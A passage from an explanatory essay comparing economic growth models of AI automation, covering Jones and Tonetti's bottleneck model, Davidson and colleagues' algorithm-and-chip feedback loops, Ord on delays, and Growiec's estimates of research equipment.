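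| Software, 2% of costs | × 1.005 | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of costs | × 1.11 | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| 95% of equally weighted tasks | × 2.1 | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

In the last row, s is 0.95, so the multiplier is 20^(σ/(1−σ)). It is finite for every σ below 1, but its size depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly.

The journal version of Jones's essay counts cognitive work as half of all inputs. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor, Jones still calculates a gain of only 19 percent. That figure corresponds to σ = 0.2.

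The formula can also understate the gain, because it holds the amount of work on all other tasks fixed. If machines took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to other jobs. If they make up half the workforce and are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 is 48 percent instead of 19. The difference is larger in the 95 percent case. If people did every task at the start and then all moved to the last 5 percent, each remaining task would have 20 times as many workers, and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. The formula is therefore a ceiling only if displaced workers stay idle. Even a 72-fold gain would happen only once, though, and growth after that would depend on how fast people improve at the remaining tasks.

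### How fast people improve at their own tasks

Jones and Tonetti infer this from data on US private business from 1950 to 2023. They begin with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and machinery do not explain. In their model, its growth has two parts:

growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

The baseline is people's improvement at their own tasks plus any change in Z. The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

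Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.3, automation accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, of the growth, which leaves −0.1 percent for the baseline. Machines must then have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed productivity growth of 1.2 percent.

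The −0.1 is an upper limit and the 3.6 is a lower limit because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over next are, on average, at least as labor-intensive as the tasks that stay human.

The finding that people have hardly improved since 1950 leaves out gains from more schooling, which are already removed from the official data, and gains from better tools, which the model attributes to machines. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices or writing essays *without a computer*.

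In this account, past growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

The weakest part of the evidence is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. The list could include only tasks that people could in principle do and that existed at the start of the period. For private business, the average automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate the margin of error.

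They test their results against other values of σ and a lower automation rate:

| Private business, percent per year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

The lead holds for any σ in this range. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, the lead nearly disappears, and the lower limit for the software sector becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti estimated a lead of at least 5 points across sectors in their January 2026 draft, but at least 3 in the March version.

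### When some tasks stay human forever

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a research equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here R is research spending, a fixed share of national output, so research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, and automating production also automates research. The model uses λ = 1 and φ = −2, a value from earlier estimates for the United States. A 1 percent rise in knowledge makes machines about 4.1 percent more productive at their tasks and people 0.5 percent more productive at theirs (the elasticity θ = 0.5).

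Suppose that machines can never do some of the tasks. Machines keep improving at all the others, which eventually become so abundant that they no longer limit output. Output is then proportional to what people can produce in the remaining tasks, which is A^θ L. Research spending is a share of this, so

dA/dt is proportional to (A^θ L)^λ × A^φ = L^λ A^(φ+λθ)

This is Jones's 1995 equation with a total knowledge exponent of φ + λθ. The long-run growth rate of knowledge follows in the same way as before:

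g_A = λn/(1 − φ − λθ)

Output per person grows θ times as fast as knowledge. With λ = 1, φ = −2, θ = 0.5 and population growth of 1 percent, knowledge grows by 1/2.5 = 0.4 percent a year and output per person by only 0.2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti say that growth in this case falls to a low rate based on 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. That figure applies to 2020, when knowledge grows by 1 percent a year in their model. They choose θ so that people improve half as fast as knowledge grows. As output growth slows, so does research spending, and knowledge growth eventually falls to 0.4 percent a year, so people improve by only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 percent a year. Their general formula for long-run growth gives the same result once capital's share of income has fallen to zero, as it does in this case.

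If the population is constant, growth lasts only if

**φ + λθ ≥ 1**

With θ = 0.5 and λ = 1, φ has to reach 0.5, so a positive spillover of 0.3 would not be enough. This threshold is halfway between the 0 in Growiec's earlier model, where θ is effectively 1, and the 1 in Jones's people-only equation, where θ is 0.

Jones and Tonetti's values add up to −1.5, far below the threshold. Without population growth, their equations imply that output per person eventually rises only in proportion to the fifth root of time, so each doubling takes 31 times as long as all the growth before it.

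This conclusion is much more robust than the estimated pace of automation. The condition includes neither σ nor the automation rate, although both affect the estimate of θ. If we use the halved automation rate from the robustness check and credit the entire baseline of 1.1 percent to people, θ is about 1.1, and long-run growth with a growing population rises from 0.2 to about 0.6 percent a year. With a constant population, growth still fades, because θ would have to reach 3 to offset a φ of −2.

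*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) gives reasons why θ and φ could be higher in the future than in the past. One is that innovators have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding production back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new knowledge helps with all tasks. But innovators already had that incentive in 1950, when most income went to labor, and the data show little improvement in what people can do unaided. Inventors may have responded by automating the bottlenecks, which shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do and leaves θ unchanged.

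Coey also argues that people and machines may do a bottleneck task together, so that better machines make the person more productive. Jones and Tonetti would split such a task in two. For a doctor with a better scanner, reading the image would be an automated task and talking to the patient a human one. Whether θ is low then depends partly on how finely one divides the work. If people and machines share every step, there may be no purely human task left to hold back growth.

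AI could also raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. With θ = 0.5, φ would have to rise from −2 to 0.5, meaning existing knowledge would go from being a strong obstacle to a substantial help.

### When the human share vanishes

Jones and Tonetti consider two other long-run cases. In one, machines become cheaper than people at every task by some date. Output is then proportional to the number of machines times their productivity, which keeps rising with knowledge. Growth becomes explosive, and all income goes to the owners of capital.

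In the other case, people always do at least one task, but the fraction they do shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent, because machines take over more tasks while each automated task gets cheaper. The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback from knowledge to output and back to research. Call it D:

D = λ/(1−φ) × (θ + θₖ × s_K/(1−s_K))

Here θₖ is the elasticity of machine productivity with respect to knowledge, and s_K is capital's share of income. If D is below 1, output per person grows in the long run at Dn/(1−D). With a constant population, growth lasts only if D is at least 1, and is explosive if D exceeds 1. If s_K is zero, D ≥ 1 is equivalent to φ + λθ ≥ 1.

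With the values for private business, D is about 0.95 and the long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year. The growth rate is extremely sensitive to the parameter values because D is so close to 1. Changing φ from −2 to −1.8 would push D just above 1, and growth would eventually explode. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they do in the computer industry, θₖ would be about 10 and D would be 2.06.

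In this model, the sign of the spillover therefore does not determine whether growth lasts. If humans keep doing some tasks forever, a positive φ can be too small to sustain growth, but if the human share shrinks towards zero, growth can explode even if φ is −2.

### How long the human tasks hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti simulate all three cases from 2020 with two sets of numbers. The first set assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed at its initial rate. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or 3 percent stay human forever.

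The second calibration applies the computer industry's rate of machine improvement to the whole economy. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks are never automated. In a simpler model with the same feedback and starting growth, income would become infinite in about 23 years. It takes nearly 40 years here because people still do some essential tasks until then.

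These dates have changed quickly. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February 2026 talk, puts infinite income about two centuries away under full automation. In the May slides, growth reaches 13 percent in the faster scenario, which Jones now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on a later version of the paper, dates this to 2040 and reports that σ is now 0.2.

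The slow pace depends on both σ and the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for D:

D ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial output growth

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or roughly 1. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, it would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode, but a full recalibration would change the other numbers too. The published robustness checks do not resolve this, because they test the historical estimates and do not rerun the simulations.

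Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disagrees mainly about the automation rate, and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Historical machines each did a narrow set of tasks, while AI can apply what it learns from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. Once human labor is no longer the bottleneck, a low σ between human and automated tasks no longer matters.

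Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will surpass people at any of these tasks that growth requires. Historical automation rates cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether those rates still predict future ones. If Bayesian Investor is right, the three cases still apply, but the economy would reach the fully automated case much sooner. If even a few essential tasks stay human, automating the others faster means those few set the pace of growth sooner.

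Coey raises a different objection, that the model has only one stock of knowledge. A better AI algorithm counts the same as a better fertilizer, and each speeds up research only by raising national output, which raises research spending. The model therefore leaves out any faster loop in which improvements in AI lead directly to further ones.

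## The case that software and chip research speed each other up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and three economists build a growth model of this faster loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They treat AI algorithms and chip quality as separate technologies, each with its own research equation. Better algorithms and better chips both provide more AI labor, which can then do part of the research on both technologies. They conclude that growth can become explosive while people still do most tasks, even if research on each technology has diminishing returns.

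### Two technologies that help each other

Let S be the quality of AI algorithms, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of computing. Let H be chip quality, the amount of computing that a dollar's worth of chips provides. Suppose for now that only people do research. The two growth rates are

g_S = L_S H^a / S^(β_S)

g_H = L_H S^b / H^(β_H)

L_S and L_H are the numbers of researchers in the two fields, and each β measures diminishing returns, as before. The new exponents a and b measure cross-spillovers, the help that each technology gives to research on the other. Better chips help algorithm research with strength a, for example by letting researchers run more experiments. Better algorithms help chip research with strength b, for example by searching through more chip designs.

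Growth is explosive if

a × b > β_S × β_H

If β_S = 0.5 and β_H = 0.2, the spillover exponents within the two fields are 0.5 and 0.8. Both are below 1, so without cross-spillovers, growth in each field would fade if the number of researchers stayed constant.

Now suppose both cross-spillovers are 0.3 and algorithms become 1 percent better. Chip researchers get more done, and chip quality ends up 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 percent higher than it would have been. Those better chips raise the quality of algorithms by a further 1.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.9 percent. The next rounds add 0.81 percent, then 0.73 percent, and so on. Including the original 1 percent, the gains in algorithm quality add up to 10 percent.

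The loop amplifies steady growth in the same way. If the number of algorithm researchers grows by 1 percent a year while the number of chip researchers stays constant, algorithms improve by 2 percent a year without the loop and by 20 percent with it.

If a rises to 0.4, each trip around the loop turns a gain of 1 percent into one of 1.2 percent. The gains no longer add up to a finite total, and growth is explosive.

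The table shows how algorithms improve if both research staffs stay the same size and algorithms initially improve by 20 percent a year. In the two rows with a loop, chip quality initially grows at the rate that keeps the two growth rates in proportion, which is 32 percent a year in the first of these rows and 27 percent in the second.

| Cross-spillovers (a and b) | One trip around the loop turns a 1% gain into | What happens to the 20% growth rate of algorithms |
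|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0% | Halves in 10 years |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.9% | Halves in 250 years |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 1.2% | Doubles in 75 years and becomes infinite after 150 |

With cross-spillovers of 0.3 and 0.3, growth still eventually fades to zero because the population is constant and the loop is too weak. But for several decades this economy would look much like the explosive one. In a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to explode.

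### Any number of technologies

A real economy has many technologies that draw on one another. To cover them all, write the research equation for technology i as

dA_i/dt = research input × A₁^(M_i1) × A₂^(M_i2) × …

The exponents form a square table, or matrix, called M. Its diagonal contains each technology's own spillover exponent, φ, and the other entries are cross-spillovers. Growth is explosive if

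ρ(M) > 1

where ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. To see what this number means, imagine that all technologies improve together by small percentages in a certain fixed proportion to one another. The yearly additions to each technology then rise by ρ times its own percentage improvement. If ρ is above 1, the additions rise by a larger percentage than the stocks of knowledge do, so growth speeds up.

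With only one technology, M is φ, and the condition becomes φ > 1, the requirement for explosive growth in the basic research equation. In the two-technology example, ρ is 0.985 when the cross-spillovers are 0.3 and 0.3, and 1.03 when they are 0.4 and 0.3. Both values are close to 1, so growth takes a long time to change in either case.

Economists studied such networks before anyone applied them to AI. Rachel Ngai and Roberto Samaniego modeled industries that differ in how quickly their research runs into diminishing returns and how much it benefits from existing knowledge. Ernest Liu and Song Ma used patent citations to trace which fields build on which, and asked how a government should divide research money among them. In those models people do the research, and the links between fields come from the content of the ideas. Davidson and his co-authors add a link that depends on whether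 people or AI systems do the research.

### How automation creates spillovers

Davidson and colleagues set the direct cross-spillovers to zero when they put numbers into their model, so a better chip helps algorithm research only if AI does some of that research.

AI labor in the model is the quality of algorithms times the amount of computing power in use, C. If algorithms become twice as good, the same chips do the work of twice as many AI workers. In each sector, AI does a fraction f of the tasks that people used to do, and people do the rest. The sector's effective labor is then

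L^(1−f) × (SC)^f

Suppose AI does a fifth of the tasks in algorithm research. Doubling the amount of AI labor raises effective research labor there by 15 percent, because 2 to the power 0.2 is 1.15. Putting effective labor into the research equation in place of L gives

dS/dt = δ L^(λ(1−f)) × C^(λf) × S^(φ+λf)

Better chips provide more computing power, which now appears in the equation for algorithms. Automation has therefore created a cross-spillover of λf from chips to algorithms, where there was none. It has also raised the exponent on algorithms from φ to φ + λf, because better algorithms contribute more to research on algorithms. If AI does all the research (f = 1), and φ is 0 and λ is 1, this exponent is 1. Algorithms then improve at a constant percentage rate on a fixed stock of chips, just as knowledge does in Romer's model with a fixed number of researchers.

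Knowledge here does not make people more productive at their own research tasks, as it does in Growiec's model and in Jones and Tonetti's. AI can make up for this only because the formula for effective labor lets plenty of AI work compensate for a shortage of human work, and much of the result depends on that assumption.

### How higher output pays for research

A second loop runs through the whole economy. Higher output has always paid for more machines, which raise output further. But machines have an exponent of only 0.4 in production in this model, so without automation the loop is too weak to sustain growth by itself.

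Extra output cannot buy extra people. A government that doubles its research budget can hire scientists away from other jobs and bid up their salaries, but the population stays the same. If AI can do some of the research, however, extra output can buy chips, and the chips can run more AI researchers. The model describes this with an equation for the stock of computing power:

dC/dt = H s_C Y − d C

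Here s_C is the share of output spent on chips, and d is the share of computing power that wears out each year. Chip quality, H, multiplies the spending because better chips provide more computing power for the same money.

AI also strengthens the ordinary feedback loop between machines and output. If AI does a fraction f_Y of the tasks that produce goods and services, the combined exponent on machines and chips rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6f_Y. At full automation the exponent reaches 1, and growth can continue through investment alone, as in Jones and Manuelli's model.

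AI companies already show signs of this loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it can run through a single firm's revenue before it shows up in national output. They cite estimates that leading AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors' expectations, rather than current revenue, still finance most of the companies' spending. The loop is much harder to detect in the national economy. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

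### The condition for explosive growth

All the loops pass through AI labor, so we can measure their total strength by increasing AI labor by 1 percent and tracing the effects in each sector.

- In **algorithm research**, AI does a fraction f_S of the tasks, so effective research labor rises by f_S percent. The returns to research are about 1, and algorithms end up f_S percent better.
- In **chip research**, effective labor rises by f_H percent. The returns to research are about 5, so chip quality ends up 5f_H percent higher.
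- In **all other research**, effective labor rises by f_A percent. The returns are only 0.32, so other technology improves by 0.32f_A percent. Output rises with it, and some of the extra output goes into machines, which raise output again. With an exponent of 0.4 on machines, the total effect on output is 0.32/(1 − 0.4) = 0.53 times f_A percent.
- In **the production of goods and services**, labor's share of income is 0.6, so output first rises by 0.6f_Y percent. After the extra investment in machines, it is up by f_Y percent.

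Better algorithms and better chips provide more AI labor directly, and higher output provides more by paying for chips. The extra 1 percent of AI labor therefore leads to a further gain, in percent, of

f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y

Growth is explosive if this sum is above 1. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the model, gives the same condition with 0.53 rounded to 0.5. The figures for the returns to research come from studies of how much research was needed for past progress.

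If λ is 1, returns of 5 for chips, 1 for algorithms and 0.32 for all other technology correspond to spillover exponents of 0.8, 0 and about −2.1. Only chip research has a positive spillover, and it is too weak to sustain growth by itself with a constant population. Automation can still make growth explosive in this model, so the sign of the spillover does not determine whether growth explodes. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's case of a vanishing human share.

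If the sum is below 1 and the population is constant, growth eventually fades to zero, no matter how much automation speeds it up in the meantime. If the sum is exactly 1, growth can continue at a steady rate.

Below the threshold, the loops amplify the effect of population growth on output. With population growth of 1 percent a year and the same degree of automation in every sector, the equations above give long-run output growth of 1.5 percent without AI, 3.5 percent when AI does 8 percent of tasks, and 14 percent when it does 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues likewise put the share needed to double growth at about 8 percent. The effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold because the loops amplify one another.

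### How much automation it would take

Setting the sum equal to 1 gives the thresholds in the second column below. The other two columns repeat the calculation with lower returns to chip research.

| Where AI does some of the tasks | Chip returns of 5 | Chip returns of 2.5 | Chip returns of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sector equally | 13% | 20% | 28% |
| Algorithm and chip research only | 17% | 29% | 50% |
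| Chip research only | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Algorithm research only | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Other research and production only | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each percentage is a share of the tasks within a sector. Chip researchers are a very small part of the workforce, so automating a fifth of their tasks would leave almost all jobs unchanged. This automation can still have a large effect because chip designs are nonrival.

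The 2025 slides begin with a popular argument from the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner that automating AI research is enough to set off intense feedback loops, which would then lead to the automation of everything else. By the condition above, fully automating algorithm research gives a sum of almost exactly 1, the borderline between fading and explosive growth, so a small error in the estimated returns could change the answer. Chip research would push the sum above 1 with much less automation.

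Automating a percentage point of chip research has five times the effect of doing the same in the production of goods and services, and about nine times the effect of doing so in other research. The later column's figure of ten times for goods and services does not follow from the published condition.

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all algorithm research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. This economy reaches a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The sum in this case is 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or 1.33. Most of the excess over 1 comes from automating 5 percent of the tasks in chip research.

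The date is so close partly because AI progress is already fast. The column cites estimates that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year since 2012, measured by the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. In the two-technology example with cross-spillovers of 0.4 and 0.3, growth took 150 years to become infinite because algorithms initially improved by 20 percent a year. If they instead initially tripled in efficiency each year, and chip quality kept pace, it would take 27 years.

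The baseline simulation also assumes unusually high investment rates, which affect the date of explosive growth but not whether it occurs. An economy that invests less builds up its stock of AI workers more slowly, but the share of output that goes into chips does not appear in the condition for explosive growth.

### The returns to chip research

Chip research accounts for 5 of the 7.53 points that full automation of every sector would add to the sum. If its returns were 1, like those of algorithm research, the threshold for equal automation in every sector would rise from 13 to about 28 percent. Chip research alone could then cause explosive growth only if AI did all of it.

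There is good reason to expect lower returns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the figure of 5 reflects all the inputs to chip research together, including laboratories, equipment and test production. AI researchers add only thinking. If thinking accounts for half of the combined effect, doubling it alone brings 2.5 doublings of chip quality, and the threshold for chip research alone rises from 20 to 40 percent.

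Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of about 100 within the current paradigm, and by about a million if engineers came close to Landauer's minimum energy per computation. A hundredfold improvement is fewer than seven doublings. With returns of 5, it would take only about 2.5 times the research that people have done so far, and the millionfold improvement would take only about 16 times. High returns strengthen the loop but also use up the available improvements quickly, so returns of 5 cannot last through an explosion.

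Forethought still thinks that doubling the cognitive input would probably more than double chip quality. It estimates about a 50 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation with the algorithm loop alone, and about 75 percent with the chip loop as well. These are rough judgments that leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

The result also depends on algorithm returns, which the slides list as 0.825 for one chess program and about 1.3 for other software. With 0.825, the six-year scenario has a sum of 1.15, so growth is still explosive. If chip returns are also 1 instead of 5, the sum drops to 0.95 and growth eventually fades if the population is constant, even though neither change is extreme.

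### What the model assumes about human tasks

The formula for effective labor has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. This rules out bottlenecks, so effective labor can grow without limit as AI labor increases, though it grows slowly. If AI does 13 percent of tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labor raises effective labor 2.5-fold, and a millionfold increase raises it sixfold.

With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI started out doing 13 percent of the work, effective labor would rise by only 15 percent even if AI became infinitely abundant. With Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, it would rise by 6 percent. The 13 percent threshold therefore does not answer their argument, because it rests on the assumption that bottlenecks do not exist.

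Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI. As the number of AI workers grows, each further percentage increase adds less to output, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". They argue that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This requires the human-only share to keep shrinking, but the calculation of the thresholds assumes that it stays fixed.

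Researchers could test whether the elasticity is 1. If it is, employers in a sector where AI does 20 percent of the tasks would always spend 20 percent of their labor budget on AI, no matter how cheap or abundant it became. If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls as AI gets cheaper. The share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen in this way as computers got cheaper. There is no such evidence yet for AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of AI companies' research budgets that goes to running AI researchers.

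The model also uses one number, S, for the quality of algorithms in every sector, so a better algorithm makes AI more productive by the same percentage whether it is improving other algorithms, designing chips or serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Davidson's co-author Basil Halperin, consider the possibility that AI instead improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Algorithm research could then speed up without the rest of the economy speeding up as much. Better algorithms would contribute less to chip research and output than in Davidson's model, and both of the larger loops depend on those contributions.

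Even within algorithm research, some parts may be harder to automate than others. Suppose training an AI system takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Eliminating that step's compute would halve the total, so efficiency could double but rise no further. Cunningham and colleagues describe the likely result as a "growth spurt", which begins like an explosion and stalls when the other step accounts for most of the compute.

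### How long each loop takes

In the model, an improved technology speeds up research as soon as it exists, but in practice each loop takes time. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months. Putting a better chip design into production and making enough of the new chips to speed up research noticeably takes many months, or several years if it requires new factories.

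The loop through chips contributes most to the sum, but it is also one of the slower ones. If each pass took 18 months, a chip improvement could go around the loop only four times in six years. Algorithm improvements could go around theirs about 24 times in that period, but with returns of 1, that loop alone does not make growth explosive. The six-year date therefore depends on whether the loops through chips and output are fast enough.

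Toby Ord of Oxford University shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that delays also change the kind of growth that is possible. For AI capabilities to become infinite by a certain date, improvement must go around the loop infinitely many times before then, so the time each round takes must shrink quickly towards zero. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, capabilities cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the gains from each round.

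An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates this. Suppose that AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. The AIs then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a doubling can never take less than three months, the process stops accelerating in the fourth year. From then on, speed rises at a constant rate of sixteenfold a year.

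Davidson and his co-authors use continuous equations, which cannot capture this difference. In their model, explosive growth always leads to a singularity. Ord thinks growth is more likely to accelerate for a time, settle at a high rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and slow down later as technology approaches its limits. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, for example, could take decades.

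Ord's argument leaves the loops' effect on growth during the acceleration intact. Growth that rises to a steady rate of several hundred percent a year would transform an economy as surely as a singularity. But the argument means that the simulated date cannot be a forecast of infinite output. At most, it is the date by which the model must have stopped describing the economy. With long delays in chip production, the most dramatic part of the acceleration could come considerably later.

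### Are the loops strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the algorithm loop is today. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or more chips.

The calculation sets the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the effect of algorithms on capabilities at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. The estimated gain since AI coding agents arrived is around 9 percent per point, based on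 engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

They therefore conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger. This estimate is rough because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer does not speed up research by the same amount if experiments have to wait for computing power. The returns to research are also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, returns would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain.

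Their calculation leaves out chip research and the loop through output, both of which add to the algorithm loop in Davidson's model. At 9 percent per point, the algorithm loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the other loops would have to add 0.4 to reach 1. If tasks have an elasticity of 1, this would require automating about 8 percent of chip research when the returns to that research are 5, or about 40 percent when they are 1.

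## What research equipment contributes, and what limits it

With a constant population, growth fades in Jones's original equation, which leaves out machines, but machines used in research can sustain it in Growiec's model and in Davidson and colleagues' model. Long-run growth therefore depends largely on how far machines can make up for a fixed number of researchers.

### Research with bare hands

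Suppose that people in Growiec's model do research with only their minds and bodies. Research hardware is then human muscle, ζN, and research software is human thinking, AhN:

dA/dt = A^φ Φ(ζN, AhN)

As knowledge grows, researchers have ever better ideas for experiments but the same number of hands to carry them out. Because the two inputs are complements, research output approaches A^φ × cζN, and the growth rate of knowledge approaches

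g_A = cζN / A^(1−φ)

This is Jones's equation again. Growiec found that growth fades if φ is below 1 and lasts only at φ = 1. A fixed stock of equipment gives the same result, because it raises research output only once.

Without growing equipment, if φ = 0.5 and knowledge initially grows at 1.67 percent a year, its growth rate falls to 0.9 percent after a century and 0.6 percent after two. In the earlier example with growing equipment, the rate rose to 3.4 and then 5.3 percent. The smallest φ that can sustain growth thus falls from 1 to 0 when equipment grows, because better thinking is of little use in research without the means to act on it.

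### Equipment in US research

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated what equipment contributed to US research between 1968 and 2019. No official series was the right length, so they built one from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's R&D investment figures. They adjusted annual private and public investment for inflation, added it to the existing stock, and wrote off 15 percent of the stock each year.

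They measured research labor by the working hours of scientists, engineers, programmers and similar occupations, because no survey records in enough detail who does research. They measured research output by new patent applications. Equipment grew by 3.4 percent a year and research labor by 2.1 percent, so equipment per researcher nearly doubled over the period. Patent applications grew by 3.2 percent a year.

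They then fitted a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, in which the productivity of each input can change over time. They used data on wages, interest rates and depreciation to help estimate the elasticity. The two best-fitting versions give elasticities of 0.76 and 0.79.

These values limit what equipment can do alone. If equipment accounts for a third of research costs, as Growiec and his co-authors assume in one of the two versions, and the elasticity is between 0.7 and 0.8, unlimited equipment would raise the number of patents by a factor of 2.6 to 5. Any further increase would require more researchers or more productive ones.

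Researchers' productivity rose by 1.1 percent a year. The productivity of equipment fell until the early 1980s, rose while universities and laboratories adopted computers and the internet, and stopped rising around the 2008 financial crisis. After adjusting for productivity, Growiec and colleagues find that research labor grew faster than equipment. They conclude that researchers lack the equipment to find new ideas, and that more investment could relieve the shortage. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors had argued that ideas are getting harder to find, which Growiec and colleagues consider too simple an explanation.

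The evidence that research equipment and labor are complements is stronger than the evidence of an equipment shortage. Equipment grew faster than labor in the raw figures, so the shortage appears only after adjusting for productivity, which nobody can observe directly.

A more basic weakness of the equipment series is that it follows accumulated research spending more closely than it follows the stock of microscopes and computers. In the US national accounts, R&D investment means the cost of doing research, including researchers' pay, and machines account for only part of it. The estimated elasticity may therefore partly describe how well current researchers can substitute for past research.

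### What patents can show

A patent application shows that someone considered an invention worth protecting, but not how much the invention adds to output. Growiec and his co-authors note that firms now patent more readily. The average patent may have become less valuable, or firms may hold a growing pool of ideas they have not yet brought to market.

Steady growth depends on the percentage each researcher adds to the stock of patents, rather than on the number of patents. Applications per researcher rose by 1.1 percent a year, but fell by 1.3 percent a year when measured as a percentage of all patents in force.

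The three economists repeated their estimates using two other measures of research output, the number of highly cited patents and the growth of total factor productivity.

| Measure of research output | Elasticity between equipment and research labor | Yearly change in researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, 1968–2019 | 0.76 to 0.79 | +1.1% |
| Highly cited patents, to 2009 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0 to +0.8% |
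| Growth of total factor productivity, 1968–2019 | 0.6 | −2.5% |

All rows show the versions that allow for a long wave in the productivity of equipment. The elasticity is below 1 for all three measures, but researchers' productivity rises clearly only when patents measure output. When total factor productivity measures output, both researchers and equipment become less productive. Growiec and his co-authors suggest that bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may keep firms from using new inventions.

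Even the patent results fall short of what Growiec's model requires for growth to last with a constant population. If patents in force measure the stock of knowledge, then knowledge grew by 2.4 percent a year while researchers' productivity grew by 1.1 percent. Productivity therefore rose roughly with knowledge to the power 0.45, even if we credit the whole gain to knowledge, and the model requires a power of at least 1. This crude calculation suggests that with more equipment, growth would still have faded, but later.

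### Hardware and software in the wider economy

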